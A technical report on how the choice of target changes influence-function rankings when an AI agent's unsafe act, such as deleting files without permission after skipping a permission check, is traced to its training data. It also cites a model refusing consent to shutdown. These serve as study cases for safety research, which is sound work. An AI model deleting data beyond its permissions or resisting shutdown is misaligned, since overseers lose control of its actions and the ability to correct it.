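# Choosing what to measure when tracing an AI agent's unsafe behaviour to its training data

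## Training-data attribution and agent episodes: the basics

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. Developers use them to find mislabelled data and to trace a behaviour back to the texts that taught it. The second use matters for safety because language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Agents sometimes take unsafe actions, such as deleting a file they should have kept. A developer who finds a record of such an action wants to know which training examples made it more likely. To use an attribution method, the developer first has to express the action as a single number computed from the model, called the *target*. The choice of target matters because different targets can rank different examples highest.

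### The counterfactual question and its price

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and retrain the model. Doing this for every example in a fine-tuning set of ten thousand takes ten thousand training runs, and Koh and Liang already called the procedure prohibitively slow for models far smaller than today's.

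Randomness in training makes the effect of removing an example even harder to measure. The same dataset can yield different models, depending on the initial parameters and the order of the data (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025, *MAGIC*). A single retraining therefore mixes the effect of the missing example with random variation, so one must either average over many runs or hold every source of randomness fixed.

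The usual alternative is to estimate the effect of a small change. Each training example has a weight in the training loss, where 0 leaves the example out, 1 is ordinary training, and 2 counts it twice. An example's *influence score* is the rate at which the target changes when the example's weight is raised slightly. Computing it requires no retraining, and the same score can estimate the effect of either adding or removing the example, since to a first approximation removing it has the opposite effect of adding a second copy.

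### The influence function

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $f(\theta)$ for the target, $z$ for a training example and $L(z,\theta)$ for the training loss on it. For a language model this loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the example's tokens, the word pieces in which the model reads and writes. The score is then

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

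The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ rises as each parameter increases. Training on $z$ pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on other examples, and allows a larger push where the loss is nearly flat. The leftmost gradient, $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$, lists how fast the target rises as each parameter increases. The product of the three terms is one number per training example.

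At the minimum of the training loss, the total gradient is zero. Adding a little extra loss $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ moves the minimum by a small shift $\delta$. For the gradient to be zero there too, we need $H\delta + \epsilon\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta) = 0$, so $\delta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$. This shift changes the target by $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\delta$, and dividing that change by $\epsilon$ gives the formula.

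Large models violate the first assumption. Their training stops before reaching an exact minimum, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so $H$ may have no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Hessian with a better-behaved relative, the Gauss–Newton matrix, and adds a small constant to its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. The score then describes how the model would respond to the extra weight if it had to stay close to its current state. The formula also assumes a single training loss, while many agents go through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn. The paper covers only pretrained models and lists the combination with fine-tuning as future work.

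In this report, **a positive score means that more weight on the example raises the target.** *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the formula with this reading for any differentiable $f$. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of *removing* an example, so its expression has no minus sign and a positive value means that more weight on the example lowers the target. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign but use the loss on a test point as their target, so a helpful example has a negative score. A reader who mixes up these conventions will mistake examples that suppressed an unsafe act for ones that caused it.

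### Three approximations

For a large model, $H$ is too big to write out because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Three workarounds are common in the literature.

- **TracIn**, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, drops the curvature and approximates how much the training steps that used an example lowered the loss on a test text, by multiplying the two gradients at several saved checkpoints and adding up the results, each weighted by the learning rate.
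- **TRAK**, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximates the network by a simpler model that is linear in its parameters, and compresses the gradients by random projection until the curvature matrix is small enough to invert.
- **EK-FAC**, which Grosse and colleagues used to reach models of 52 billion parameters, approximates the curvature itself, treating each layer separately and building its block from two much smaller matrices.

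These computational shortcuts can make attribution scores less accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few checkpoints from a training run can reduce TracIn's accuracy. EK-FAC's assumptions hold only approximately, which leaves a bias that more computation does not remove, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. Scale is no longer the main obstacle, since Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several of these methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs. However, the scores may not predict what happens on retraining. Luo and colleagues found that doubling or deleting high-scoring examples did not reliably change behaviour as predicted.

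### Where the target enters

The target $f$ enters the formula only through its gradient, $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$; the Hessian and the training example's gradient do not depend on it. Changing only $f$ can therefore change the ranking, even with the same model, data and approximation.

A made-up case with two parameters shows how much the choice of target can change the scores. Suppose extra weight on example A pushes the parameters in the direction $(3, -1)$, and extra weight on example B pushes them in the direction $(1, 2)$. These directions are the products $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$ for the two examples. If the target rises with the first parameter only, its gradient is $(1, 0)$, so A scores 3 and B scores 1. If the target rises with the second parameter only, A scores −1 and B scores 2, so the example that looked like the main cause of the behaviour now appears to work against it.

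Adding the two targets together gives the gradient $(1, 1)$ and scores of 2 for A and 3 for B, which are the sums of the earlier scores. Scores add this way in general, which is useful for anything that unfolds over time. *IF-CPS* (2026), a study of controllers for physical systems, adds up a loss for every time step of a run, giving later steps less weight. This yields the ordinary influence formula with one combined gradient on the target's side. But whoever defines the target must choose the weights, and different weights can change the ranking.

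Several targets can share most of the computation in a search. Most of the compute goes into calculating a gradient for every candidate training example, and those gradients are the same whatever the target. Grosse and colleagues estimate that covering a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute for each query as the pretraining did, so they process dozens of queries in one pass, compressing each query's gradient so that they all fit in memory. They checked the compression on short texts, and it may lose more information on an agent's record of many thousands of tokens.

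Almost anything can serve as a target. Ilyas and Engstrom define a measurement function as any map from a model's parameters to a single number, such as the loss on a test sample. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, define their "behavior of interest" in the same way, but require it to be differentiable because the formula uses its gradient. In their experiments, the target is the strength of a direction in the model's internal activations.

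Most work does not use the freedom. According to Kowal and colleagues, attribution typically starts from a single test example, and the survey by Deng and colleagues lists the negative log-likelihood of a text as a common target for language models. Grosse and colleagues follow the same pattern. In one of their queries the prompt tells an assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent, and the completion is a refusal. The target is the log-probability of that completion given that prompt:

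$$f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked sequence was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal appears lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. Ranking sequences is a sensible way to explain where one particular refusal came from.

It fits less well when the behaviour is broader than any one answer. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, causes misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, so no single reply represents the behaviour. One response is to average over many prompts. Luo and colleagues study when models decline to answer by averaging the log-likelihood of the response over 300 unanswerable questions, but each item is still one question with one reply.

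### What an agent episode is

*PABU* (2026) describes an agent episode as a sequence that begins with a user's request. The agent takes an action, such as a tool call, and the environment returns a response. Actions and responses alternate until the agent gives its final answer or runs out of steps.

At step $t$, the agent reads $o_t$ and then takes action $a_t$. The *history* $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is everything the agent has read and done before choosing $a_t$. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of WebShop, a simulated online store, where $o_t$ is the current web page together with the shopping instruction, and $a_t$ is a short text command to search or click.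 A language model's action is a string of tokens, usually with some written reasoning before the command, and the action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps is a product of the two parties' contributions:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{policy}} \;\times\; \underbrace{p(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}}.$$

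Only the policy terms contain $\theta$. How a shop's server answers a click depends on the server and on the click, and retraining the agent does not alter it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and on differentiating, the environment's part drops out:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

This is convenient because the formula doesn't need the environment's probabilities, which nobody knows. Liu, Xiong and colleagues use the same split to compare two agents on one recorded episode, where the environment terms cancel. The split fails if the environment includes a copy of the model under study, such as a simulated user, and that copy would be retrained too.

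The split is also easy to get wrong, because an episode is stored as one long text that includes the tool's responses. A language model assigns probabilities to the response tokens even though it didn't write them. Those probabilities depend on $\theta$, so they are not the environment terms in the equation above. Standard fine-tuning of agents leaves these tokens out of the loss and trains only on the reasoning and the actions, as *ACC* (2026) explains. If the default target is computed over the whole record, it includes them, and part of the ranking will reflect which examples taught the model to predict web pages.

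### Why one prompt and one answer do not settle it

Suppose a WebShop agent is told to spend at most $50 and buys something for $90. The default target requires a prompt and an answer, which could be the history just before the purchase and the click on the "buy" button. However, that click is identical in every legitimate purchase, so the training examples that raise its probability may be the ones that taught the agent to complete purchases at all. The agent may have made its mistake several steps earlier, when it dropped the price limit from its reasoning or opened the wrong product page. Each step has its own history and action, so one recorded episode can yield a dozen prompt-and-answer pairs, and the default provides no basis for choosing among them.

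Taking all the actions together avoids that choice, but it counts every routine search as heavily as the decision that went wrong. It also ties the target to one exact sequence of words. The agent could have overspent on a different product, with different reasoning, and a developer worried about the agent presumably cares about those episodes too.

Robotics researchers faced a version of this problem first. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) observe in *CUPID* that existing techniques relate a single labelled prediction to a single training sample, whereas a robot succeeds or fails through a long series of decisions. They keep the influence formula but change its target from the probability of an action to the policy's expected return, which is its average score over the episodes it would produce. A robot's return is simple to define because the task either succeeds or fails. For an unsafe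 act by a language-model agent, someone must first decide what counts as the act and which situations to average over.

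## One unsafe act, five targets: a worked example

According to a log, an agent deleted a file without permission. Asking which training data led to this can mean several things, each with its own target. A small constructed example makes the differences easy to see because readers can work out every score by hand.

### Five questions about one deletion

Each target holds some things fixed as logged and lets others vary, so changing the training data can affect only the things that vary.

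| Question | Target | Held fixed | Free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action, given this history? | Log-probability of the action | The history and the wording of the action | The probability of that one action |
| Why this whole episode? | Log-likelihood of the logged episode | Every action and every environment response in the log | The probability of each logged action |
| Why does the model show this concept? | Reading of a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations | The text the model reads, and the probe | How strongly the activations point along the probe |
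| How often does the agent do this here? | Behaviour rate on one task | The task and the environment's rules | Everything the agent does, including how it arrives at the act |
| How often does it do this in general? | Behaviour rate over a prompt set | The prompts and the weight of each | Everything the agent does on each prompt |

Research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents has mostly not addressed how often a behaviour occurs. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys and counted 105 papers on single actions, 11 on single episodes and 192 on the policy as a whole. None let a user pick out a pattern of behaviour and ask for an explanation of it. Their example is a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. The problem is how often it plays the song, because each play is a fine choice on its own and there is nothing to explain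 about any single action.

An unauthorised deletion is a problem even if it happens only once, but a developer may still care more about how often it happens.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for using two targets on the same kind of agent, in small reinforcement-learning settings such as grid worlds and simulated driving. It used the log-probability of one action in one state to follow how a habit formed, such as a car learning to slow down behind another. It used a stand-in for the agent's expected return to find training records that held learning back. In those records, the training algorithm had often misjudged how good the recorded action was.

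### What counts as the act

The unsafe act could be one step, a chain of steps, or the outcome.

Some safety benchmarks avoid the choice by labelling whole episodes. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, collected 1,000 synthetic agent episodes and gave each a single verdict, safe or unsafe, with no labels on individual steps. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a family of safety classifiers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, states the rule behind the labels:

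$$\text{episode unsafe} \iff \text{at least one step is unsafe}.$$

This rule catches an agent that does something harmful halfway through and then ends with a harmless message, which checking only the last turn would miss. It works well for counting unsafe episodes, but it doesn't help with computing the log-probability of the unsafe step because it doesn't identify which step was unsafe.

Step-level definitions identify a particular step, but they differ on which one. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses the *first hazard step*, the earliest action whose execution would cause a concrete hazard, so an action that only looks suspicious does not qualify. *StepSafe* (2026) marks three points in an unsafe episode: the first observable signal, the boundary at which a monitor should stop the agent, and the last action that the monitor could still prevent. If an agent skips a permission check and then deletes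 a file, the first hazard step is the deletion, because skipping the check destroys nothing. The skipped check could still be the first observable signal in *StepSafe*.

*Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, explains that labelling every step of a malicious task as harmful confuses the task's purpose with what each step does, while labelling the preparatory steps as harmless understates their risk. The study marks only the steps that directly carry out the attack, and warns that leaving the other steps unmarked does not mean they are free of risk.

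Preparatory steps are common. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, annotated 532 unsafe actions by tool-using agents. In 38% to 44% of them, depending on the source of the episodes, the annotations include at least one intermediate step that helped carry out the act. The study traces each act to earlier parts of the same episode, not to training data, but a target that covers only the final action would treat those steps as fixed context.

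Defining the act by its outcome is difficult too. Li and colleagues describe each unsafe episode by where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed. When three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe episodes, their labels matched the benchmark's 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and for the harm, but only 67.3% for what the agent did wrong. People seem to agree less about the act than about its cause or consequences, which is awkward because most targets need someone to name the act first.

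In the example below, the act is the deletion of the file by any route.

### The constructed agent

The agent has no permission to delete files. It makes or skips the permission check, then deletes the file or leaves it alone. It also writes ten formatting tokens, such as the brackets around a tool call, which don't affect the deletion. Each probability is a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, of its own parameter.

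| Decision | Parameter | Probability | Gradient of its log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check | $a$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Delete after skipping | $b$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Delete after checking | $c$ | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Get a formatting token right | $d$ | 0.8 for each of ten | 0.2 for each |

The last column follows from the gradient of $\log \sigma(x)$, which is $1 - \sigma(x)$. This is large for unlikely decisions and small for near-certain ones.

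In the logged episode, the agent skips the check, deletes the file and gets all its formatting right. There are four training examples, and each has a log-likelihood gradient on one parameter only:

- **A** skips checks (0.9 on $a$).
- **B** deletes after skipping (0.1 on $b$).
- **C** is harmless, well-formatted text (2.0 on $d$).
- **D** deletes after checking (0.98 on $c$).

The example ignores curvature, as TracIn does, so an influence score is simply the target's gradient multiplied by the training example's log-likelihood gradient. Kowal and colleagues describe the results of this simplification as mixed. Here are all the scores:

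| Target | A: skips checks | B: deletes after skipping | C: formatted text | D: deletes after checking | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the deletion, given the history | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | B, rest tied |
| Log-likelihood of the whole episode | 0.81 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0 | C, A, B, D |
| Probe reading, $(b+c)/2$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.49 | D, B, rest tied |
| Behaviour rate on this task | 0.071 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.017 | A, D, B, C |
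| Behaviour rate over ten prompts | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.019 | D, A, B, C |

Each of the four examples ranks first in at least one row. Values can be compared only within a row, because the rows have different units. C's 4.0 is a change in log-likelihood and A's 0.071 is a change in a probability, so we can't tell which example matters more by comparing the two numbers.

### Why the order changes

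When the target is the log-probability of the deletion, only B gets a nonzero score, and it is just 0.01. The history already contains the skipped check, so whatever taught the agent to skip cannot affect this target. B's score is small because the agent already deletes nine times out of ten after skipping, which leaves the target little room to rise and makes B's own gradient small. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in their agents, where scores for an action settled near zero and became mostly noise as training converged. To find out why the agent skipped the check, an investigator has to use the log-probability of that earlier step as the target. A then scores 0.81 and everything else scores zero.

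The whole-episode likelihood ranks C first, although C has nothing to do with deleting files. The log's ten formatting tokens each add 0.2 to the target's gradient on $d$, for a total of 2.0. C's gradient on $d$ is also 2.0, so their product is 4.0. The skipped check contributes 0.81 to the scores, and the deletion contributes 0.01.

C's score is still correct for this target. A training step of size 0.1 on C raises the log-likelihood of the logged episode by about 0.37, because the agent gets better at formatting, but leaves the deletion rate at 0.108. The same step on A raises the deletion rate to about 0.115.

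Something like this happens in real language models. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false and multiple choice, to vary the task and the format separately. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same format were clearly similar, with a cosine near 0.4 after correcting for noise. Gradients from the same questions in different classes of format had a cosine near zero.

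Kim and colleagues also examined what LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity, picked for a multiple-choice benchmark. Examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. These were short question-and-answer texts that didn't involve agents, but the loss covered only the answer tokens, so leaving out the text around an action may not remove the effect of format. They add that training data in a matching format often does raise benchmark scores, but they object to treating gradient similarity as a sign of related content.

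The probe ranks D first, even though the agent in the log never made the check. This probe responds equally to $b$ and $c$, so it measures a general readiness to delete, regardless of how often each situation arises. D scores higher than B because the agent rarely deletes after checking, which gives D a gradient almost ten times as large. A scores zero because the concept the probe measures doesn't include skipping a check. In a real model, the text still has some effect. Kowal and colleagues derive that the probe's direction in activation space is the same for every input, while the text determines how the parameters affect the activations. They also found that probe and loss targets differed in how well they identified harmful fine-tuning data.

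The behaviour rate adds up the two ways in which the agent can come to delete the file:

$$R = \sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) + \bigl(1-\sigma(a)\bigr)\,\sigma(c) = 0.09 + 0.018 = 0.108.$$

For a real agent no such formula exists, and developers have to estimate the rate from sampled episodes. Here one can simply differentiate it:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial a} = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (0.9 - 0.02) = 0.0792, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial b} = 0.009, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial c} = 0.0176.$$

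A now comes first, because skipping the check raises the chance of deletion from 0.02 to 0.9. D comes second because the agent makes the check in nine episodes out of ten, so even a small rise in the deletion rate after checking can add many deletions. B scores low, even though five sixths of all deletions follow a skipped check. The agent skips the check in only a tenth of its episodes and already deletes in 90% of those, so B can change the overall deletion rate only slightly.

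The scores change again if the investigator treats skipping the check as unsafe in itself and applies the episode-level rule. The rate rises only from 0.108 to 0.118, but B's score falls to exactly zero, because every episode in which the agent skips the check is now unsafe whether or not it deletes the file.

The scores also depend on whether the agent's choices can affect the histories that the target averages over. Rachum and colleagues recommend averaging the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of situations, which avoids running the agent and gives an exact gradient. If we average the probability of deletion over one history with a skipped check and one with a completed check, D scores 0.0096 and B scores 0.0045. A scores zero because it acts only by changing which history the agent ends up in, and here the histories are fixed. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that when a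 behaviour takes several actions, a good measure has to combine the decisions at each stage, which here would include the decision to skip the check.

The last row of the table averages over ten prompts: the original task and nine others in which the environment forces the agent to make the check. The average deletion rate falls to 0.0288, and D overtakes A. A's score drops to a tenth of what it was because A has no effect on the nine forced-check prompts, while D's score rises slightly. The order depends on the mix of prompts. A leads comfortably on the original task alone, but D passes it when the share of forced-check prompts reaches about 74%. Two investigators who agree on the agent, the act and the method could therefore name different examples because one had collected more forced-check prompts.

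Even the sign of a score can depend on the question. One of the contrastive targets that Rachum and colleagues describe compares the probability of the same action in two situations. The investigator might ask why the agent is so much more likely to delete after skipping the check than after making it. The target is then $\sigma(b) - \sigma(c)$, which is 0.88. B scores 0.009 and D scores −0.019. D's score is negative because D trains the agent to delete files after a check, which narrows the gap.

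### Dividing by the length of the episode

Long episodes have more tokens and usually larger gradients, so it is tempting to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. For a single episode, this cannot change the ranking. If $f$ is the log-likelihood and $n$ the length, then

$$\mathcal{I}_{f/n}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}_f(z)$$

for every training example $z$, and dividing a list of numbers by the same positive constant leaves their order alone. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, make the same point about a related family of methods. The logged episode has twelve tokens if the skip and the deletion count as one each. Dividing by twelve gives C 0.33, A 0.068, B 0.0008 and D 0. C is still first.

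The order can change when the target combines several episodes and divides each by its own length. If we add a two-token episode in which the agent makes the check, deletes the file anyway and writes no formatting, summing the two log-likelihoods gives scores of 4.0 for C, 0.96 for D, 0.72 for A and 0.01 for B. Dividing each log-likelihood by its episode's length before summing gives 0.48 for D, 0.33 for C, 0.023 for A and 0.0008 for B. D moves to the top because the division multiplies the short episode's weight relative to the long one by six.

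### Comparing two rankings

With four examples, one can compare rankings by eye. With a hundred thousand, one needs a summary, and different summaries can give different impressions.

*Spearman's correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the examples' positions in the two lists. *Kendall's correlation* is the number of pairs of examples that the lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for identical ones. *Top-k overlap* is the share of one list's first $k$ examples that are also in the other's first $k$. The *Jaccard index*, a variant, divides the number of shared examples by the number that appear in either top $k$.

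| Rankings compared | Spearman | Kendall | Shared in top 1 | Shared in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate on this task and over ten prompts | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Whole-episode likelihood and behaviour rate on this task | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

The two behaviour rates correlate well, but the most influential example differs between them. Long lists can differ much more at the top, even when they correlate well. *Vertex-subgraph eigenvector centrality for connected induced subgraphs* (2026), a paper on ranking the members of a network by importance, compares two rankings of a Facebook network. Their Spearman correlation was 0.95, but their top 1% had almost no members in common. For the top 20%, the Jaccard index reached about 0.66.

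For attribution, the top of the list usually matters most, because those are the examples a developer will read or remove. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) avoids Spearman's correlation partly for this reason, since the many examples near the bottom can dominate it. One alternative in that paper is to ask whether the top $m$ of one list fall within the top $M$ of the other, with $M$ larger than $m$. This separates a small reshuffle from a real change of candidates. Another is *rank-biased overlap*, which combines the overlap $A_k$ at every depth $k$ with weights that shrink further down the list:

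$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1} A_k, \qquad 0 < p < 1.$$

A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top.

The log-probability of the deletion gives A, C and D a score of zero, so nothing determines which of them comes second. If the software breaks ties alphabetically, the top two are B and A, which share one member with the top two for the behaviour rate, A and D. If C comes second instead, they share none. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) reports that handling ties properly can change rank-biased overlap substantially compared with breaking them at random or by an arbitrary label. Real influence scores are seldom exactly zero, but many are so close to it that their order is mostly noise, which causes much the same problem.

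The investigator also has to decide whether to rank by signed score or by absolute value. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, point out that both are valid for gradient methods. For the contrastive target above, B ranks first by signed score and D ranks first by absolute value.

Two rankings may disagree because they come from different attribution methods. Schoenegger and Roth kept the queries the same and compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods that used the same source of information, such as gradients or internal activations, agreed only moderately on the full ranking, and methods that used different sources agreed little. To see the effect of the target, an investigator therefore has to keep the method fixed. Repeating the attribution for one target with new random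 seeds also helps show how much disagreement arises by chance. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small language model through reinforcement learning and tried to trace it to individual training episodes. After Nautiyal controlled for the fluency of the text, the results changed from one seed to the next.

If the two rankings still disagree after these checks, how to interpret the disagreement depends on what each target was for. Tamine and colleagues scored the training data of simple classifiers twice, once by contribution to accuracy and once by contribution to the F1 score, another standard measure of classifier quality. With Shapley values, which average an example's effect over many subsets of the data, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.47 on another. They conclude that such a ranking is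 not a reliable guide when it depends on an arbitrary choice between two equally good measures. That is reasonable when both measures are meant to capture the same thing, but the log-probability of a deletion and the rate of deletions are meant to capture different things, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to match. A developer who wants to explain the log can start with B and then move the target back to the skipped check, while one who wants fewer deletions on this task should look at A.

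Agreement between rankings can also mislead. An example with a large gradient tends to score high on any target it affects, so two rankings may agree simply because the same examples have large gradients. In Nautiyal's experiment, ranking training steps by gradient size, without any target, found the planted behaviour at more than four times the rate of chance. On two of three seeds, it did at least as well as the best method that used a target. In all five rows of the constructed example, B ranks below every other example with a non-zero score because its gradient is small. Ranking by gradient size alone would give C, D, A, B. Comparing the other rankings with this one shows how much of their agreement comes from the training examples rather than the targets.

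## Log-probability of selected tokens

The narrowest target covers only the tokens in which the agent commits the unsafe act. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the files, writes "The March backups look unused, so I will remove them", and calls `delete_file` on the backups, although nobody gave it permission to touch them. An investigator can include only the tokens for this act in the target.

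### Choosing the tokens

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of the logged episode and $M$ the *mask*, the set of marked positions. The target is

$$f_M(\theta) = \sum_{i \in M} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ is all the text before token $i$. To compute it, the investigator feeds the recorded text to the model, which generates nothing new and only assigns a probability to each token. Adding up the log-probabilities at the marked positions gives the target, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives $\nabla_\theta f_M$. The rest is the ordinary influence formula.

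The log-probability of a marked token is conditional on everything before it, including the agent's own earlier words. The backup example has at least three sensible spans to mark, and each corresponds to a different question.

| Marked tokens | Held fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence of reasoning | The request and the file listing | Why did the agent plan to remove the backups? |
| The tool name | The above, plus the plan | Given the plan, why delete the file and not archive it? |
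| The file path | The above, plus the tool name | Given that the agent is deleting something, why this file? |

If the whole sentence of reasoning is marked, training examples that taught the agent to write "look unused" could score high without having anything to do with deletion, because most of the sentence's dozen or so tokens have to do with phrasing. Marking only the word "remove" avoids most of this, but it treats "so I will" as fixed context, and by that point the agent has more or less decided to do something. With tool names, most of the signal usually comes from the first token. If the tokenizer splits `delete_file` into three pieces, the last two are almost certain once the model has written "delete".

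If it is unclear where the act begins, a comparison with an earlier model may help. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares a safety-trained chat model with its base model and picks out the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, in order to protect safety training during later fine-tuning. An investigator could similarly run the logged episode through the agent and through a checkpoint from before its fine-tuning. Positions where the recorded token became much more likely are candidates for the mask, but some may not belong in it, because fine-tuning also makes the format of tool calls much more likely.

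This target gives no credit to training data that led the agent into the logged history, whichever tokens the mask selects. In the deletion example, the data behind the skipped check got no credit. Moving the mask back to an earlier step helps only in part, because the history before that step is still fixed.

### Near-certain actions leave little signal

As the deletion example showed, the log-probability of a near-certain action has a small gradient. This is the *saturation* problem, and it carries over to language models, which give each option a raw score, called a *logit*, and turn the logits into probabilities. For a choice between deleting and asking first, let $u$ be the logit for deleting minus the logit for asking. The probability of deleting is then $p = \sigma(u)$, and

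$$\nabla_\theta \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta u.$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 when the agent deletes half the time and 0.01 when it deletes 99% of the time.

With more than two options, write $u_k$ for the logit of option $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_k = \sum_{j \neq k} p_j\,(\nabla_\theta u_k - \nabla_\theta u_j).$$

The weights $p_j$ add up to $1-p_k$, so the gradient again shrinks as option $k$ becomes certain. Wang and colleagues write the gradient of the training loss as a product in which one factor is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so training examples that the model already predicts confidently also have small gradients.

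For a single token, saturation does not change the ranking in exact arithmetic, because $1-p$ multiplies every training example's score by the same number. But if the software stores probabilities in half precision, 0.9999 rounds to 1, so the factor and every score become exactly zero and the ranking is lost.

Saturation does change the ranking when the mask covers several tokens. Suppose the word "remove" had a probability of 0.3 and the tool name, coming after the plan, had a probability of 0.98. Their factors are 0.7 and 0.02, so "remove" counts 35 times as heavily as the tool name. If an investigator marks both, the ranking in effect depends only on "remove".

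One remedy is to use the log-odds:

$$f(\theta) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla_\theta f = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log p}{1-p}.$$

In the two-option case this gradient is $\nabla_\theta u$, with no shrinking factor. Park and colleagues use this target for image and text classifiers, with $p$ as the probability of the correct class. They chose it mainly because it allows a classifier with many classes to be treated as a logistic regression, for which good attribution formulas already exist. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes an extension to language models, which averages the classifier target over all the next-token predictions in a text.

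For one token, log-odds and log-probability give the same ranking, since their gradients differ only by a positive constant. When averaged over several tokens, they can give different rankings, and log-odds can make the ranking worse. For example, compared with log-probability, log-odds multiplies the gradient of a closing bracket with a probability of 0.9999 by 10,000. An investigator who uses log-odds over a span should therefore leave brackets and other fixed syntax out of the mask.

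Another difficulty arises when an agent can take the same unsafe action in more than one way. Dividing the many-option formula by $1-p_k$ shows that the log-odds gradient compares the chosen option with every alternative, weighting each by its share of the remaining probability. Say the agent calls `delete_file` with probability 0.90, opens a command line to delete the file that way with probability 0.09, and asks the user with probability 0.01. Nine tenths of the weight then goes to comparing two ways of deleting the file, and only a tenth to comparing `delete_file` with asking the user, which is the comparison that matters for safety.

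### Comparing the act with a safe alternative

A *contrast target* lets the investigator choose the comparison. With $h$ for the history, it is

$$f(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a^{\text{unsafe}} \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(a^{\text{safe}} \mid h).$$

A positive score means that giving the training example more weight makes the unsafe continuation more likely relative to the safe one. The example may do this by making deletion more likely or by making the agent less likely to ask.

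If the two continuations differ in a single token, the gradient is the difference between the two logits' gradients, and the factor $1-p$ disappears. Tokens before the differing token cancel exactly, but shared tokens after it cancel only in part, because the text before them differs.

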